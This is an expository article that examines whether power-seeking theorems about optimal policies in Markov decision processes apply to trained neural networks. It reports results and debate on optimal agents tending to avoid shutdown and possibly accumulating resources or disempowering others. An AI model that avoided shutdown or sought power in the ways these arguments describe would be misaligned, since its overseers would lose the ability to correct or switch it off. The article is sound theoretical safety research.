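# The gap between theorems about idealized agents and the behavior of trained neural networks

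## Agents in theorems and agents made by training

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that pursue the aims their designers intend. Part of the field is experimental, and researchers train neural networks and test what they do. Another part is theoretical and consists largely of proofs about an *idealized agent*, a decision-maker defined by mathematical assumptions. A mathematician assumes, for example, that the agent always takes the best available action, that its preferences never conflict, or that it can compute for as long as it likes, and then works out what follows. Nobody has built such an agent. The systems companies build are *trained networks*, neural networks whose internal numbers are set by a long, automatic process of adjustment. Alignment researchers disagree about how much a proof about idealized agents establishes about trained networks.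 This matters because some of the field's main reasons for concern began as arguments about idealized agents.

### Instrumental convergence

The best known of those arguments concerns the means AI systems would use to pursue their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In his account, a system that seeks a goal has reason to model its own workings and improve itself. A self-improving system will go on to clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. Almost all such systems will then guard that function against modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, though Omohundro allowed that a few would want to change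 their own utility functions.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. He wrote that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent with a goal that reaches into the future can, in many scenarios, do more for that goal if it survives, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. It has a similar present reason to keep its final goals as they are. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with many other plans, but nobody would say they have a drive to file them.

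Neither paper contains a theorem about trained networks, and neither defines "a wide range" precisely. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes the claim precise and proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. The result applies within a standard mathematical model of choice and depends on what that model contains.

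### A decision problem with three states

The model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability of moving to each next state. The agent's earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number.

Suppose a delivery robot moves between three places, and every move succeeds.

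| State | Reward per step | Moves available |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | 1 | stay, or go to the corridor |
| Corridor | 0 | go on to the warehouse, or go back to the depot |
| Warehouse | 3 | stay |

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. This robot has two options in the depot and two in the corridor, so it has four possible policies. Because the robot runs forever, the plain sum of rewards is infinite for any policy worth considering, so it cannot be used to compare them. Modellers instead choose a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any starting state.

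Start the robot in the depot. If it stays, it earns

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

If it walks to the warehouse, it earns 1 now, nothing in the corridor, and 3 per step from then on:

$$1 + \frac{3\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, staying is worth 10 and leaving 25.3, so the optimal policy is to leave. At $\gamma = 0.2$, staying is worth 1.25 and leaving 1.15, so the optimal policy is to stay. The optimal policy changes at $\gamma = 1/3$. Changing the rewards can also change the optimal policy. If the reward in the depot were 5 instead of 1, staying would be optimal at any discount rate.

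A policy is optimal relative to a particular MDP, reward function and discount rate, regardless of how anyone found it or whether anyone could. Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents. They make the generous assumption that the agent has solved its problem perfectly, and study what such solutions have in common.

### What training does

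A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes in numbers that encode a text or an image, multiplies and combines them through many layers, and outputs other numbers. In a language model, the outputs are probabilities for the next fragment of text. The multipliers are called parameters. Large models have billions of them, which start out more or less random.

Training sets the network's parameters by repeating the same steps many times. The software runs the network on a batch of examples and scores the output with a loss, a number that is larger when the output is worse. It then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The software nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch.

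Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, complained that most earlier arguments about AI risk used abstract concepts from classical AI and never connected them to how neural networks are trained. Their example was a network trained in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict parts of its data from other parts, which for text mostly means predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning, it then produces answers or takes actions, a reward function scores them, and updates make high-scoring behavior more likely. The reward function in their example is a model of human judgments, but developers also use rewards that a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests.

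"Reward" means different things in the two settings. In an MDP, the reward function determines which policies are optimal, while in training, a reward is a number used to calculate the next update. Training never compares the network with every alternative policy or verifies that the final parameters are the best ones.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, have a name for the belief that training delivers a model that really does satisfy its objective: the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. To show how it fails they use a standard decomposition from statistical learning theory. The loss that counts here is the average over all the situations a network will meet in use. (Maximizing a reward is the same as minimizing its negative, so the formula covers reinforcement learning too.) Write $L_{\text{best}}$ for the loss of the best function of any kind, $L_{\text{net}}$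 for the loss of the best one this network could represent, $L_{\text{data}}$ for the loss of the one that does best on the training data, and $L_{\text{trained}}$ for the loss of the one that training actually produces. Then

$$L_{\text{trained}} - L_{\text{best}} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{trained}} - L_{\text{data}})}_{\text{optimization error}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{data}} - L_{\text{net}})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{net}} - L_{\text{best}})}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

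Approximation error exists because a finite network cannot represent every function. Estimation error comes from learning on a limited and often biased sample of the world. Optimization error arises because developers stop training after a finite amount of computation, usually well short of the true minimum.

Maier and colleagues assert that none of the three terms can be negative, but optimization error sometimes is. A training run that stops early sometimes performs better in use than the exact minimum on the training data would, which is one reason engineers stop early. The mistake matters little, because the total still cannot be negative, since $L_{\text{best}}$ is by definition the lowest possible loss, and the terms would cancel exactly only by a remarkable coincidence.

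Still, "not exactly optimal" is a weak finding, since no real bridge exactly matches the engineer's equations either. Estimation error is the most troubling of the three because it can be small on average but large in particular situations. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned to recognize insects from natural photographs. It can fail when an insect appears against an unusual background because it learned to associate insects with foliage. Because the loss is an average over situations, a network can score close to the optimum overall and still behave quite differently from an optimal policy in the rare situations that most interest someone worried about power or survival.

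### The form of a transfer argument

Whenever someone moves from a proof about an idealized agent to a claim about a trained network, the reasoning has the same shape:

1. Any system with features $A_1$ to $A_n$ has property $P$.
2. This network has $A_1$ to $A_n$, or has them nearly enough.
3. So this network has $P$.

We call the whole step *transfer*, and we call each claim that a real system has one of the features a *modelling assumption*. For power-seeking, the features include following an optimal policy for some reward function in an environment described by an MDP with the right symmetries. $P$ is a tendency to keep options open.

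A proof establishes only line 1, and rechecking it, by hand or by machine, adds no support for line 2. Philosophers of science draw the same boundary. The article *Modeling* describes modelling as a kind of surrogate reasoning with two distinct steps, using a model to represent a target indirectly and analysing the model. Proving theorems is part of the analysis, but line 2 is a claim about representation, so evidence for it has to come from studying networks and how they are produced. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that they expected future work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

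If line 2 fails, line 3 loses this support but could still be true. Maier and colleagues, for example, deny that training yields optimal systems, but argue that strong optimization pressure would favor self-preservation and resistance to control, and that the gap between intended and actual behavior would make this worse. The fact that networks are not optimal therefore refutes an argument that they will seek power, but does not show that they are safe.

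Most of the difficulty is in deciding how close to optimal a policy must be for a theorem about optimal policies to describe its behavior. In the robot example with $\gamma = 0.34$, just above the switching point, leaving the depot is worth about 1.525 and staying about 1.515, so the theorem "every optimal policy leaves" is true. But a robot that never leaves earns 99.3 percent of the best possible total. It is nearly optimal by any ordinary standard, yet it does the opposite of what the theorem describes. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the same robot would earn only about 40 percent of the optimum, so a reasonably good policy would have to leave. The required closeness depends on the margin between the values of the best and next-best actions, and nobody has a table of those values for a real network in a real environment.

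The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives a condition, which it credits to Laymon, for applying conclusions about an ideal case to real systems. Scientists can apply what they learn from the ideal case to systems some distance from it if behavior gets steadily closer to the ideal behavior as the real situation is refined toward the ideal one. For example, a model of motion on frictionless ice is useful for real ice, which has low friction, because reducing friction brings the skater's motion closer to the model. The condition fails when there is a singular limit, meaning that the system at the limit behaves differently from systems short of it, however close to the limit they are. The theory of phase transitions is the standard source of examples. Researchers in both physics and alignment therefore need a separate argument that a real system is close to an ideal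 one.

### Three families of idealized agent

Alignment theory relies mainly on three kinds of idealized agent. *Optimal policies* earn the highest expected discounted reward possible in an MDP. *Expected-utility maximizers* come from coherence theorems, proofs that an agent which meets certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximized the average value of some utility function. *Reasoners with unlimited computation* include AIXI, an agent defined mathematically by Marcus Hutter that plans with a mixture of all computable environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Line 2 requires near-optimal behavior for the first kind of agent, consistent preferences for the second, and a resemblance between bounded and unbounded reasoning for the third.

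### Where the scarce work lies

Some people who work on alignment theory hold that nearly all the difficulty is now in line 2. They argue that theorems about agents apply to networks only as far as the modelling assumptions hold for networks. Proof automation, the use of AI systems to find proofs, cannot justify those assumptions, because the search for a proof begins after somebody has chosen them. Even if proofs become easy to find, justifying the assumptions will be as hard as before.

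Recent philosophical work on power-seeking gives the first half of this view some support. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes that the power-seeking theorems assume a particular kind of goal, typically a discounted sum of rewards over time, and a good deal about the decisions the agent faces. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, so results with such specific premises can lend it only limited support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that showing agents to be power-seeking in any problematic sense requires more substantive assumptions about their nature and motivations. It adds that technical assumptions about a system's architecture may play a major role.

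The evidence so far on the second half of the view comes from mathematics. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) reports that the main bottleneck is moving from proving lemmas toward keeping formal statements faithful and fitting results together. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that a machine-checked proof shows only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. Whether a formal statement matches what a mathematician meant is a narrower question than whether it fits a trained network. A person could also accept one half of the view without the other, agreeing that assumptions are the scarce resource but still expecting automated proof to help, for instance by deriving the same conclusion from weaker premises, which would leave less to justify.

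The main rival view is that every science begins with simplified models, and that alignment theorists need not apologize for using them. Physicists use frictionless planes and economists use omniscient agents, and in many cases researchers later add the missing complications one at a time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that specialized in this kind of theory, argued for this view in a post titled *MIRI's Approach*. MIRI chose its research problems by asking what would remain unsolved even if the task were far easier, for example with enormous computing power and a very simple goal.

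MIRI's favorite precedent is chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. The entry *unbounded analysis* explains that this search would end because drawing rules make the tree of legal games finite, but no real computer could carry it out. Decades later, Deep Blue beat the world champion without computing the full tree, but it relied on the concepts of game tree and backtracking search that Shannon's solution had made clear. MIRI gives probability theory the same role. Engineers use it to see where a system that handles uncertainty will fail, even though nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner.

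This is a serious defence of theorems as a source of concepts, but it does not show that their results transfer to trained networks. The value of Shannon's paper did not depend on assuming that Deep Blue would play like a perfect player. A theorist needs line 2 to forecast that a network will seek power, but not to develop concepts. MIRI also chose its precedents with hindsight from theories that succeeded, and formal theories that led nowhere are harder to list. MIRI expected that any highly reliable AI system would need at least some components that engineers build from the ground up for safety and transparency, but engineers mostly did not build today's trained networks that way.

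Physicists had to justify the frictionless plane with experiments. They could polish a real plane, watch the ball roll farther, and see its behavior approach the ideal. The equivalent for optimal policies would be to train a series of networks closer and closer to the optimum and check whether their choices, not just their scores, converge on what the theorem describes.

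## What the power-seeking theorem for optimal policies proves

The power-seeking theorem is a good test of transfer because Turner and colleagues spelled out almost everything that line 1 depends on. The theorem is a group of results. They circulated an early version in 2019 and had broadened it considerably by the time they presented it in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They fix an environment, leave the reward function open, and ask which actions are optimal for more of the possible reward functions.

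### Describing an agent's options

Their running example has eight states. With plain names in place of their symbols, the moves are:

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | left gate, right gate or shutdown |
| Left gate | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | stay, or go to L2 |
| L2 | back to L1 only |
| Right gate | R1 or R2 |
| R1 | stay, or go to R2 |
| R2 | stay, or go to R1 |
| Shutdown | stay forever |

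Every move succeeds. The right side looks like the better place to be, since the agent can settle in either R1 or R2, while on the left it can settle only in L1. To make that comparison exact, Turner and colleagues describe a policy by how much time the agent spends in each state, counting later steps for less. They call this list of numbers a *visit distribution*:

$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\left[\mathbf e_{s_t}\right]$$

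Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ is the state the agent starts from, and $\mathbf e_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step $t$ and 0 for every other state. If the delivery robot from the previous section walks from the depot to the warehouse at $\gamma=0.9$, its visit distribution is 1 for the depot, 0.9 for the corridor and 8.1 for the warehouse. Multiplying these by the rewards 1, 0 and 3 and adding the results gives 25.3, the same value as before. The value of a policy is always a weighted sum like this, and the weights don't depend on the rewards. The set of all visit distributions an agent can produce from a state therefore describes its options for every reward function at once.

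From the start state, going left offers four visit distributions and going right offers six. Swapping each state on the left with its counterpart on the right (left gate with right gate, L1 with R1, L2 with R2) turns the four left-hand distributions into four of the six right-hand ones. In the paper's terms, the right-hand set *contains a copy* of the left-hand set. The swap, written $\phi$, must return every state to its original position when applied twice, as it does here.

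One of the two remaining options on the right is to go straight to R2 and stay there, which is uniquely the best plan for some reward functions. The other is to pass through R1 once and then settle in R2. This is never uniquely best, because the agent should stay in R1 if R1 gives more reward and should go directly to R2 if R2 does. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution *non-dominated* if it is uniquely best for at least one reward function at some discount rate. The others can be ignored in several of the proofs.

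### POWER

Among the philosophical accounts of power, Turner and colleagues pick the one on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging, over many reward functions, how well an optimal agent could do from a given state. They write the result in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

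$\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best value available from $s$ under the reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for being in $s$, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount weights on the remaining steps add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the fraction in front rescales them to add up to 1, which puts POWER on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

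Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in shutdown has one possible future, and on average it earns 1/2 per step. An agent in R1 can settle in R1 or R2, whichever pays more, and the larger of two such draws averages 2/3. L1 falls in between. If L2 pays more than L1, the agent can visit L2, but it can't stay there and has to spend every other step in L1. So it gets the better of the two rewards on the first step, the third, the fifth and so on, and the reward of L1 on the rest:

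$$\text{POWER}(\text{L1},\gamma)=\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac23+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ this is about 0.59. The ranking agrees with intuition: 1/2 for shutdown, 0.59 for L1, 2/3 for R1.

The gain from each extra option shrinks quickly on this measure. With rewards drawn in the same way, the best of $n$ end states has an average reward of $n/(n+1)$, so the second option adds about 0.17 and the hundredth about 0.0001.

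The ranking also depends on $\mathcal D$. If $\mathcal D$ puts all its probability on a reward function that is 1 in shutdown and 0 everywhere else, shutdown has the most POWER. A theorem about power-seeking therefore needs a precise sense in which such cases are exceptions, ideally without assuming which reward functions are likely.

### "Most" as a vote within each orbit

Turner and colleagues do this with permutations. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions you can get by shuffling which state gets which reward. The delivery robot's rewards of 1, 0 and 3 have an orbit of six reward functions, because three different numbers can be assigned to three states in six ways.

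They then compare two quantities, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that depend on the reward function, such as the POWER of two states. They write $f_1\ge_{\text{most}}f_2$ when, for every reward function $R$,

$$\#\{R'\in\text{orbit}(R): f_1(R')>f_2(R')\}\;\ge\;\#\{R'\in\text{orbit}(R): f_1(R')<f_2(R')\}.$$

The paper describes this as a vote in which each member of an orbit votes for whichever quantity is larger and abstains if the two are equal. In every orbit, $f_1$ must get at least as many votes as the other quantity. The formal definition also covers orbits of probability distributions over reward functions, of which a single known reward function is a special case.

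"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary English, because it allows a tie between the reward functions that favor going right and those that favor going left. In the eight-state example, a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other seven has an orbit of eight reward functions. Going left is better for three of them (when the reward is in the left gate, L1 or L2), going right is better for three, and neither direction is better for the remaining two. If two states have a reward of 1 instead, the orbit has 28 members. At $\gamma=0.9$, going right is better for ten of them, going left is better for eight, and neither is better for the other ten. Both results satisfy "right is optimal at least as often as left for most reward functions".

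The theorem counts every permutation of a reward function equally, however plausible or bizarre it would be as a goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely to arise in practice than others. The count doesn't establish whether a result that holds for most permutations is likely to hold in practice.

### Keeping options open at any discount rate

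Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, at a state $s$. Let $F_a$ be the set of visit distributions open to the agent if it takes $a$, and $F_{a'}$ the set if it takes $a'$. Suppose $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_{a'}$. Then, for every discount rate from 0 to 1:

- If the agent can never return to $s$ after $a'$, then $a$ leads to at least as much POWER for most reward functions:

$$\mathbb E_{s_a}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_a,\gamma)\right]\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb E_{s_{a'}}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_{a'},\gamma)\right]$$

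- If the agent can get to the states beyond $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of those two actions at $s$ (or an action with identical effects), then $a$ is optimal at least as often as $a'$ for most reward functions:

$$P_{\mathcal D}(s,a,\gamma)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;P_{\mathcal D}(s,a',\gamma)$$

The two actions lead to the states $s_a$ and $s_{a'}$, and $P_{\mathcal D}(s,a,\gamma)$ is the probability that $a$ is an optimal action at $s$ when the reward function is drawn from $\mathcal D$. If $a$ also offers a non-dominated option outside the copy, as going right does with R2, the reverse claims are false for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. In some orbits, $a$ then gets more votes than $a'$, as in the one with ten votes to eight.

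The proof rests on a simple pairing. Write $V_a(R)$ for the best value the agent can get under $R$ if it takes $a$, and $\phi R$ for the reward function that results from swapping the rewards of the states that $\phi$ swaps. Suppose that under some $R$ the smaller option $a'$ is strictly better. Then

$$V_a(\phi R)\;\ge\;V_{a'}(R)\;>\;V_a(R)\;\ge\;V_{a'}(\phi R).$$

The middle inequality is the supposition. The first holds because every plan that starts with $a'$ has a copy that starts with $a$, and the swap moves the rewards along with the plan. The last holds for the same reason, since any return achievable by starting with $a'$ under $\phi R$ is also achievable by starting with $a$ under $R$. So $a$ is strictly better than $a'$ under $\phi R$.

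Each reward function that favors the smaller option therefore has a partner in the same orbit that favors the larger one. No two of them share a partner, because the swap can be undone, so at least as many reward functions in the orbit favor the larger option as favor the smaller one. The condition about reaching the states beyond ensures that the swap doesn't change the value of any third action. In the example, $\phi$ leaves shutdown unchanged, so shutdown is worth the same under $R$ and $\phi R$. If going left is the best of the three moves under $R$, going right is the best under $\phi R$.

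This argument is about counting and doesn't involve a desire for power or any other psychology. Once the copy exists, the conclusion is hard to dispute.

### Where a patient agent ends up

Exact copies at every discount rate are rare. Turner and colleagues themselves describe the symmetries that Proposition 6.9 needs as "hard-to-satisfy". Their main result, Theorem 6.13, gets by with less, because it considers only an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. One-off rewards along the way don't matter to such an agent. All that counts is the share of time it spends in each state in the long run, which the paper calls a *recurrent state distribution*, or RSD:

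$$\mathbf d=\lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$$

From the start of the eight-state example, the agent has six of these. It can stay in L1, R1, R2 or shutdown, alternate between L1 and L2, or alternate between R1 and R2.

Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of RSDs available from $s$. Theorem 6.13 has two conditions. $D$ must contain a copy of $D'$, and the non-dominated RSDs outside both sets must not share any states with those inside. Then

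$$P_{\mathcal D}(D,\text{average})\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;P_{\mathcal D}(D',\text{average}),$$

where each side is the probability that some RSD in the set maximizes average reward. In words, agents that maximize average reward tend to end up in the larger set.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state $x$ that the agent can reach with certainty and stay in. If there is at least one other such state, then

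$$P_{\mathcal D}(\text{RSD}(s)\setminus\{\mathbf e_x\},\text{average})\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;P_{\mathcal D}(\{\mathbf e_x\},\text{average}).$$

The agent tends to end up somewhere other than $x$. If there is also a third such state, the reverse claim fails.

This conclusion is mild for most states. A robot will tend not to idle in the center of a room forever, but it may well pass through. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so a policy that ends up elsewhere must never enter it. The paper therefore uses a result about long-run averages to show that optimal policies tend to avoid being switched off.

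The corollary guarantees only that shutdown doesn't win the vote. In simple cases you can work out the margin. Suppose the only places the agent can end up are shutdown and $k$ other states where it can stay, and every state has a different reward. The agent will go to whichever of these $k+1$ states pays the most. Across all the permutations, each of them has the top reward equally often. So shutdown is optimal in exactly

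$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

of the permutations. That is half of them for one alternative, a tenth for nine and a thousandth for 999. Turner and colleagues raise the question of whether a million different swaps would guarantee a stronger incentive than one does, and leave it open. Here, at least, more alternatives do mean a larger majority.

The fraction also depends on how the model represents shutdown. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the "game over" state shows the final configuration of the board, so dying in two different places produces two different states. If an agent has $m$ terminal states and $k$ ways to carry on, then by the same reasoning some terminal state is optimal in $m/(m+k)$ of the permutations, a majority when $m$ exceeds $k$. The paper's claim about Pac-Man avoids this problem because it concerns a moment when going left leads to one immediate death and the other directions lead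 to thousands of RSDs.

### What the environment has to look like

All the results assume a finite MDP whose current state the agent can see in full, a reward that depends only on the state, and a policy that is exactly optimal. Beyond that, the conditions differ:

| Result | Agent's objective | What has to match | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.9 | discounted reward, any rate | all visit distributions after the smaller action, including timing and probabilities | no return to $s$ after the smaller action (for POWER); no other way into the states beyond the two actions (for optimality) |
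| Theorem 6.13 | average reward | long-run shares of time only | other non-dominated RSDs use none of the same states |
| Corollary 6.14 | average reward | nothing further | at least two states that the agent can reach with certainty and stay in |

Turner and a critic who had read the proofs closely had a long online argument about how many interesting environments meet these conditions. The critic complained that readers had to work through about twenty definitions to find out what the theorems covered, and that informal summaries made the coverage sound wider than it was. He didn't claim that the theorems were false.

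Randomness was one point of contention. The theorems allow it. If the left path ends in one fair coin toss between two rooms and the right path, equally long, ends in a choice of two such tosses, the copy exists and the results apply. But no copy exists in a version of Pac-Man where one ghost always moves at random. The ghost's position is part of the state, so a player who stays alive spreads its time over many states in uneven proportions, while a dead player spends all its time in one. A permutation can only reorder these proportions, so it can't turn a single 1 into several fractions. The corollary doesn't help either, because it applies to Pac-Man only if the ghosts move predictably. With a random ghost, no policy can be certain of reaching any particular final screen.

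The critic was right about that version of the game. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point in their discussion section, where they write that irregular randomness can make the similarity requirement hard to satisfy and that they hope for a later theory of "almost similar" sets. The conclusion probably still holds in that version, since it would be odd if one erratic ghost removed the reasons for staying alive, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

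When two actions lead to overlapping sets of options, the power-seeking action can be optimal for only a minority of reward functions. Suppose a one-way street has five parking spots, the last of which is shutdown, and a car can stay in each spot or drive on. With random rewards and a very patient driver, the first spot has a POWER of 5/6, because all five spots are still available, while the second has 4/5. Staying in the first spot is therefore the power-seeking action, but it is optimal in only a fifth of the permutations of the rewards, because in the rest the best spot is further along.

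Turner replied that the results handle this correctly. Theorem 6.13 predicts that the car will tend to end up somewhere other than the last spot, and it does in four fifths of the permutations. The theorem makes no prediction about the first move, because the car can still reach the places ahead if it waits. He gave a rule for when one action tends both to be optimal and to seek POWER, compared with a second action, for an agent that maximizes average reward. The long-run outcomes available after the second action must be similar to some of those available after the first, and the two sets of outcomes must not overlap. The paper describes such a choice as a fork in the road. A choice between living and dying always meets the no-overlap condition, since a dead agent can't do what a living one does. Turner also agreed that the paper should have explained the conditions more plainly.

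Reversible actions fail the test for the same reason. If an agent can step into the next room and step back, it can still do everything it could have done from the first room. Corollary 6.14 does not restrict reversible moves and concerns only where the agent finally settles, so the critic went too far in concluding that the theorems do not apply wherever an agent has a reversible action. But reversible actions do have little effect on POWER. Proposition 5.5 shows that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$.

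The two also disagreed about an example in which a robot crosses a room containing a vase. The paper suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it reduces the robot's options. The critic pointed out that if you swap "intact" with "broken" in every state, each reward function that favors an intact vase becomes one that favors a broken one, so there is no majority of reward functions that favors leaving it alone. Turner narrowed the claim to whether the robot breaks the vase immediately, since a robot that waits can still break it later, but the two did not reach agreement.

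Perhaps the most serious objection concerned what counts as a state. Any environment can be given a log that records every action the agent has taken. The log changes nothing else, but different histories now never lead to the same state. The environment becomes a tree in which every branch has the same shape, including the branches after shutdown, because the log keeps recording what the agent would have done. With independent random rewards, every state in this tree has equal POWER and the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears.

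Turner accepted that instrumental convergence doesn't hold for most goals defined over such a tree, but argued that the goals people want to give an agent are highly structured and rarely concern the contents of a log. The critic answered that a security camera is much the same kind of log. Turner replied that a camera stops recording the agent's choices once the agent is destroyed, whereas the imagined log does not. That distinction is fair, but the result still depends on a modeller's decision about which differences between situations deserve their own state and their own reward, and the mathematics doesn't help with that decision.

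### When seeking POWER is a detour

The one-way street is a case where optimality and POWER conflict, and Turner and colleagues prove in an appendix that such cases can occur. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a story from *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, which corrects a misinterpretation of an early version of the theorem. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, suggested the story, and he and Vanessa Kosoy had pointed out the misinterpretation.

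Suppose a student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. The student can still go to college after trade school. Only careers bring reward, and the student is very patient. Trade school leaves three careers available, so its POWER is 3/4. College leaves two, so its POWER is 2/3. But in two cases out of three the best career requires college, and going to trade school first only delays the reward. The action that leads to more POWER is therefore optimal only a third of the time. The appendix gives the same four numbers for a small MDP.

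This rules out the simplest version of the claim, that an optimal agent heads for whichever states give it the most power. Reaching those states sometimes requires a detour. POWER measures how much an agent could get on average, while optimality is measured by how often an action is the best one. Connecting the two requires a proof with specific conditions, so the theorem is not a tautology in which "power" means "whatever optimal agents tend to do".

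In another appendix, which bears more directly on real learners, Turner and colleagues describe a state from which an agent can go left or right, with an astronomically large number of actions available at every step. On the left, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. With uniform random rewards, an optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that learns by trial and error will practically never find the two special actions. For that agent, the right offers only one usable outcome, worth 1/2 on average, while the left still offers two. So the right gives an ideal agent more power than the left does, but gives a learner less. The paper defines a version of POWER relative to what an agent knows how to do, but the main theorems concern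 the ideal version.

### What the paper proves and what it conjectures

Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits. They point out the gap between optimal and learned policies, and note that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the full state. They write that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power", although they expect the main conclusions to generalize.

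Even for optimal agents, Theorem 6.13 and its corollary cover only average reward, which corresponds to a discount rate of exactly 1. Because POWER changes smoothly with the discount rate, an action that leads to strictly more POWER at 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. The paper leaves to future work whether the same holds for how often an action is optimal.

The discussion section of "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" goes further than the proofs. It considers a real-world agent that maximizes average reward and whose designers plan to switch it off if it misbehaves, and it says that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The paper proves that optimal policies tend to avoid a terminal state in an MDP that meets the conditions. To apply that result to the off switch, someone would have to model the designers as part of the fixed rule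 that determines what happens next, include actions that would thwart them, and check that the conditions still hold. That may be possible, and the result would be disturbing, but it would be a claim about that model.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also conjectures that, at discount rates close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. The theorems don't prove this, because an MDP has only one decision-maker and the paper doesn't define what a resource is or what it would mean for one agent to gain at another's expense. The paper adds that its authors don't yet formally understand whether, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

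Philosophers still treat the 2021 result as the main formal argument for instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which calls it the Orbital Markov Model, argues that it is too weak to support the case for catastrophe. That case needs agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and an agent can find power useful while caring more about other things. Most people would find money useful, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. The theorem indeed doesn't specify how much power an agent would seek. Under the 2021 paper's definition, an action seeks POWER whenever it leads to at least as much POWER as some alternative, so a robot that stays switched on to choose between two charging stations is seeking POWER.

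## From counting reward functions to predicting what training produces

The power-seeking theorem compares numbers of reward functions, but a forecast about a trained network needs probabilities. Even if the network has a goal that some reward function describes, and pursues it optimally, getting from "most permutations favor avoiding shutdown" to "this network will probably avoid shutdown" requires an estimate of how likely training is to produce each permutation. The forecast also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, because the theorem permutes states.

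### Unequal weights

In the simple case from the previous section, a very patient agent can settle in shutdown or in any of nine other states, all with different rewards. Shutdown is best in a tenth of the permutations of these rewards. If every permutation is equally likely to become the network's goal, the network avoids shutdown with 90 percent probability.

Now suppose training makes each goal that favors shutdown $w$ times as likely as each goal that doesn't. With $k$ alternatives to shutdown,

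$$P(\text{shutdown})=\frac{w}{w+k}.$$

With nine alternatives and $w=81$, this is 81/90, so avoidance falls from 90 percent to 10 percent. The theorem is still true, and as many permutations favor avoiding shutdown as before. Four independent influences that each tripled the odds would be enough to produce a factor of 81.

The weights can also make shutdown less likely. A network that chooses shutdown at the first opportunity will do badly at most tasks, so training may make goals that favor shutdown rarer. If each of these goals is 81 times less likely than each of the others, the network chooses shutdown only once in 730 times.

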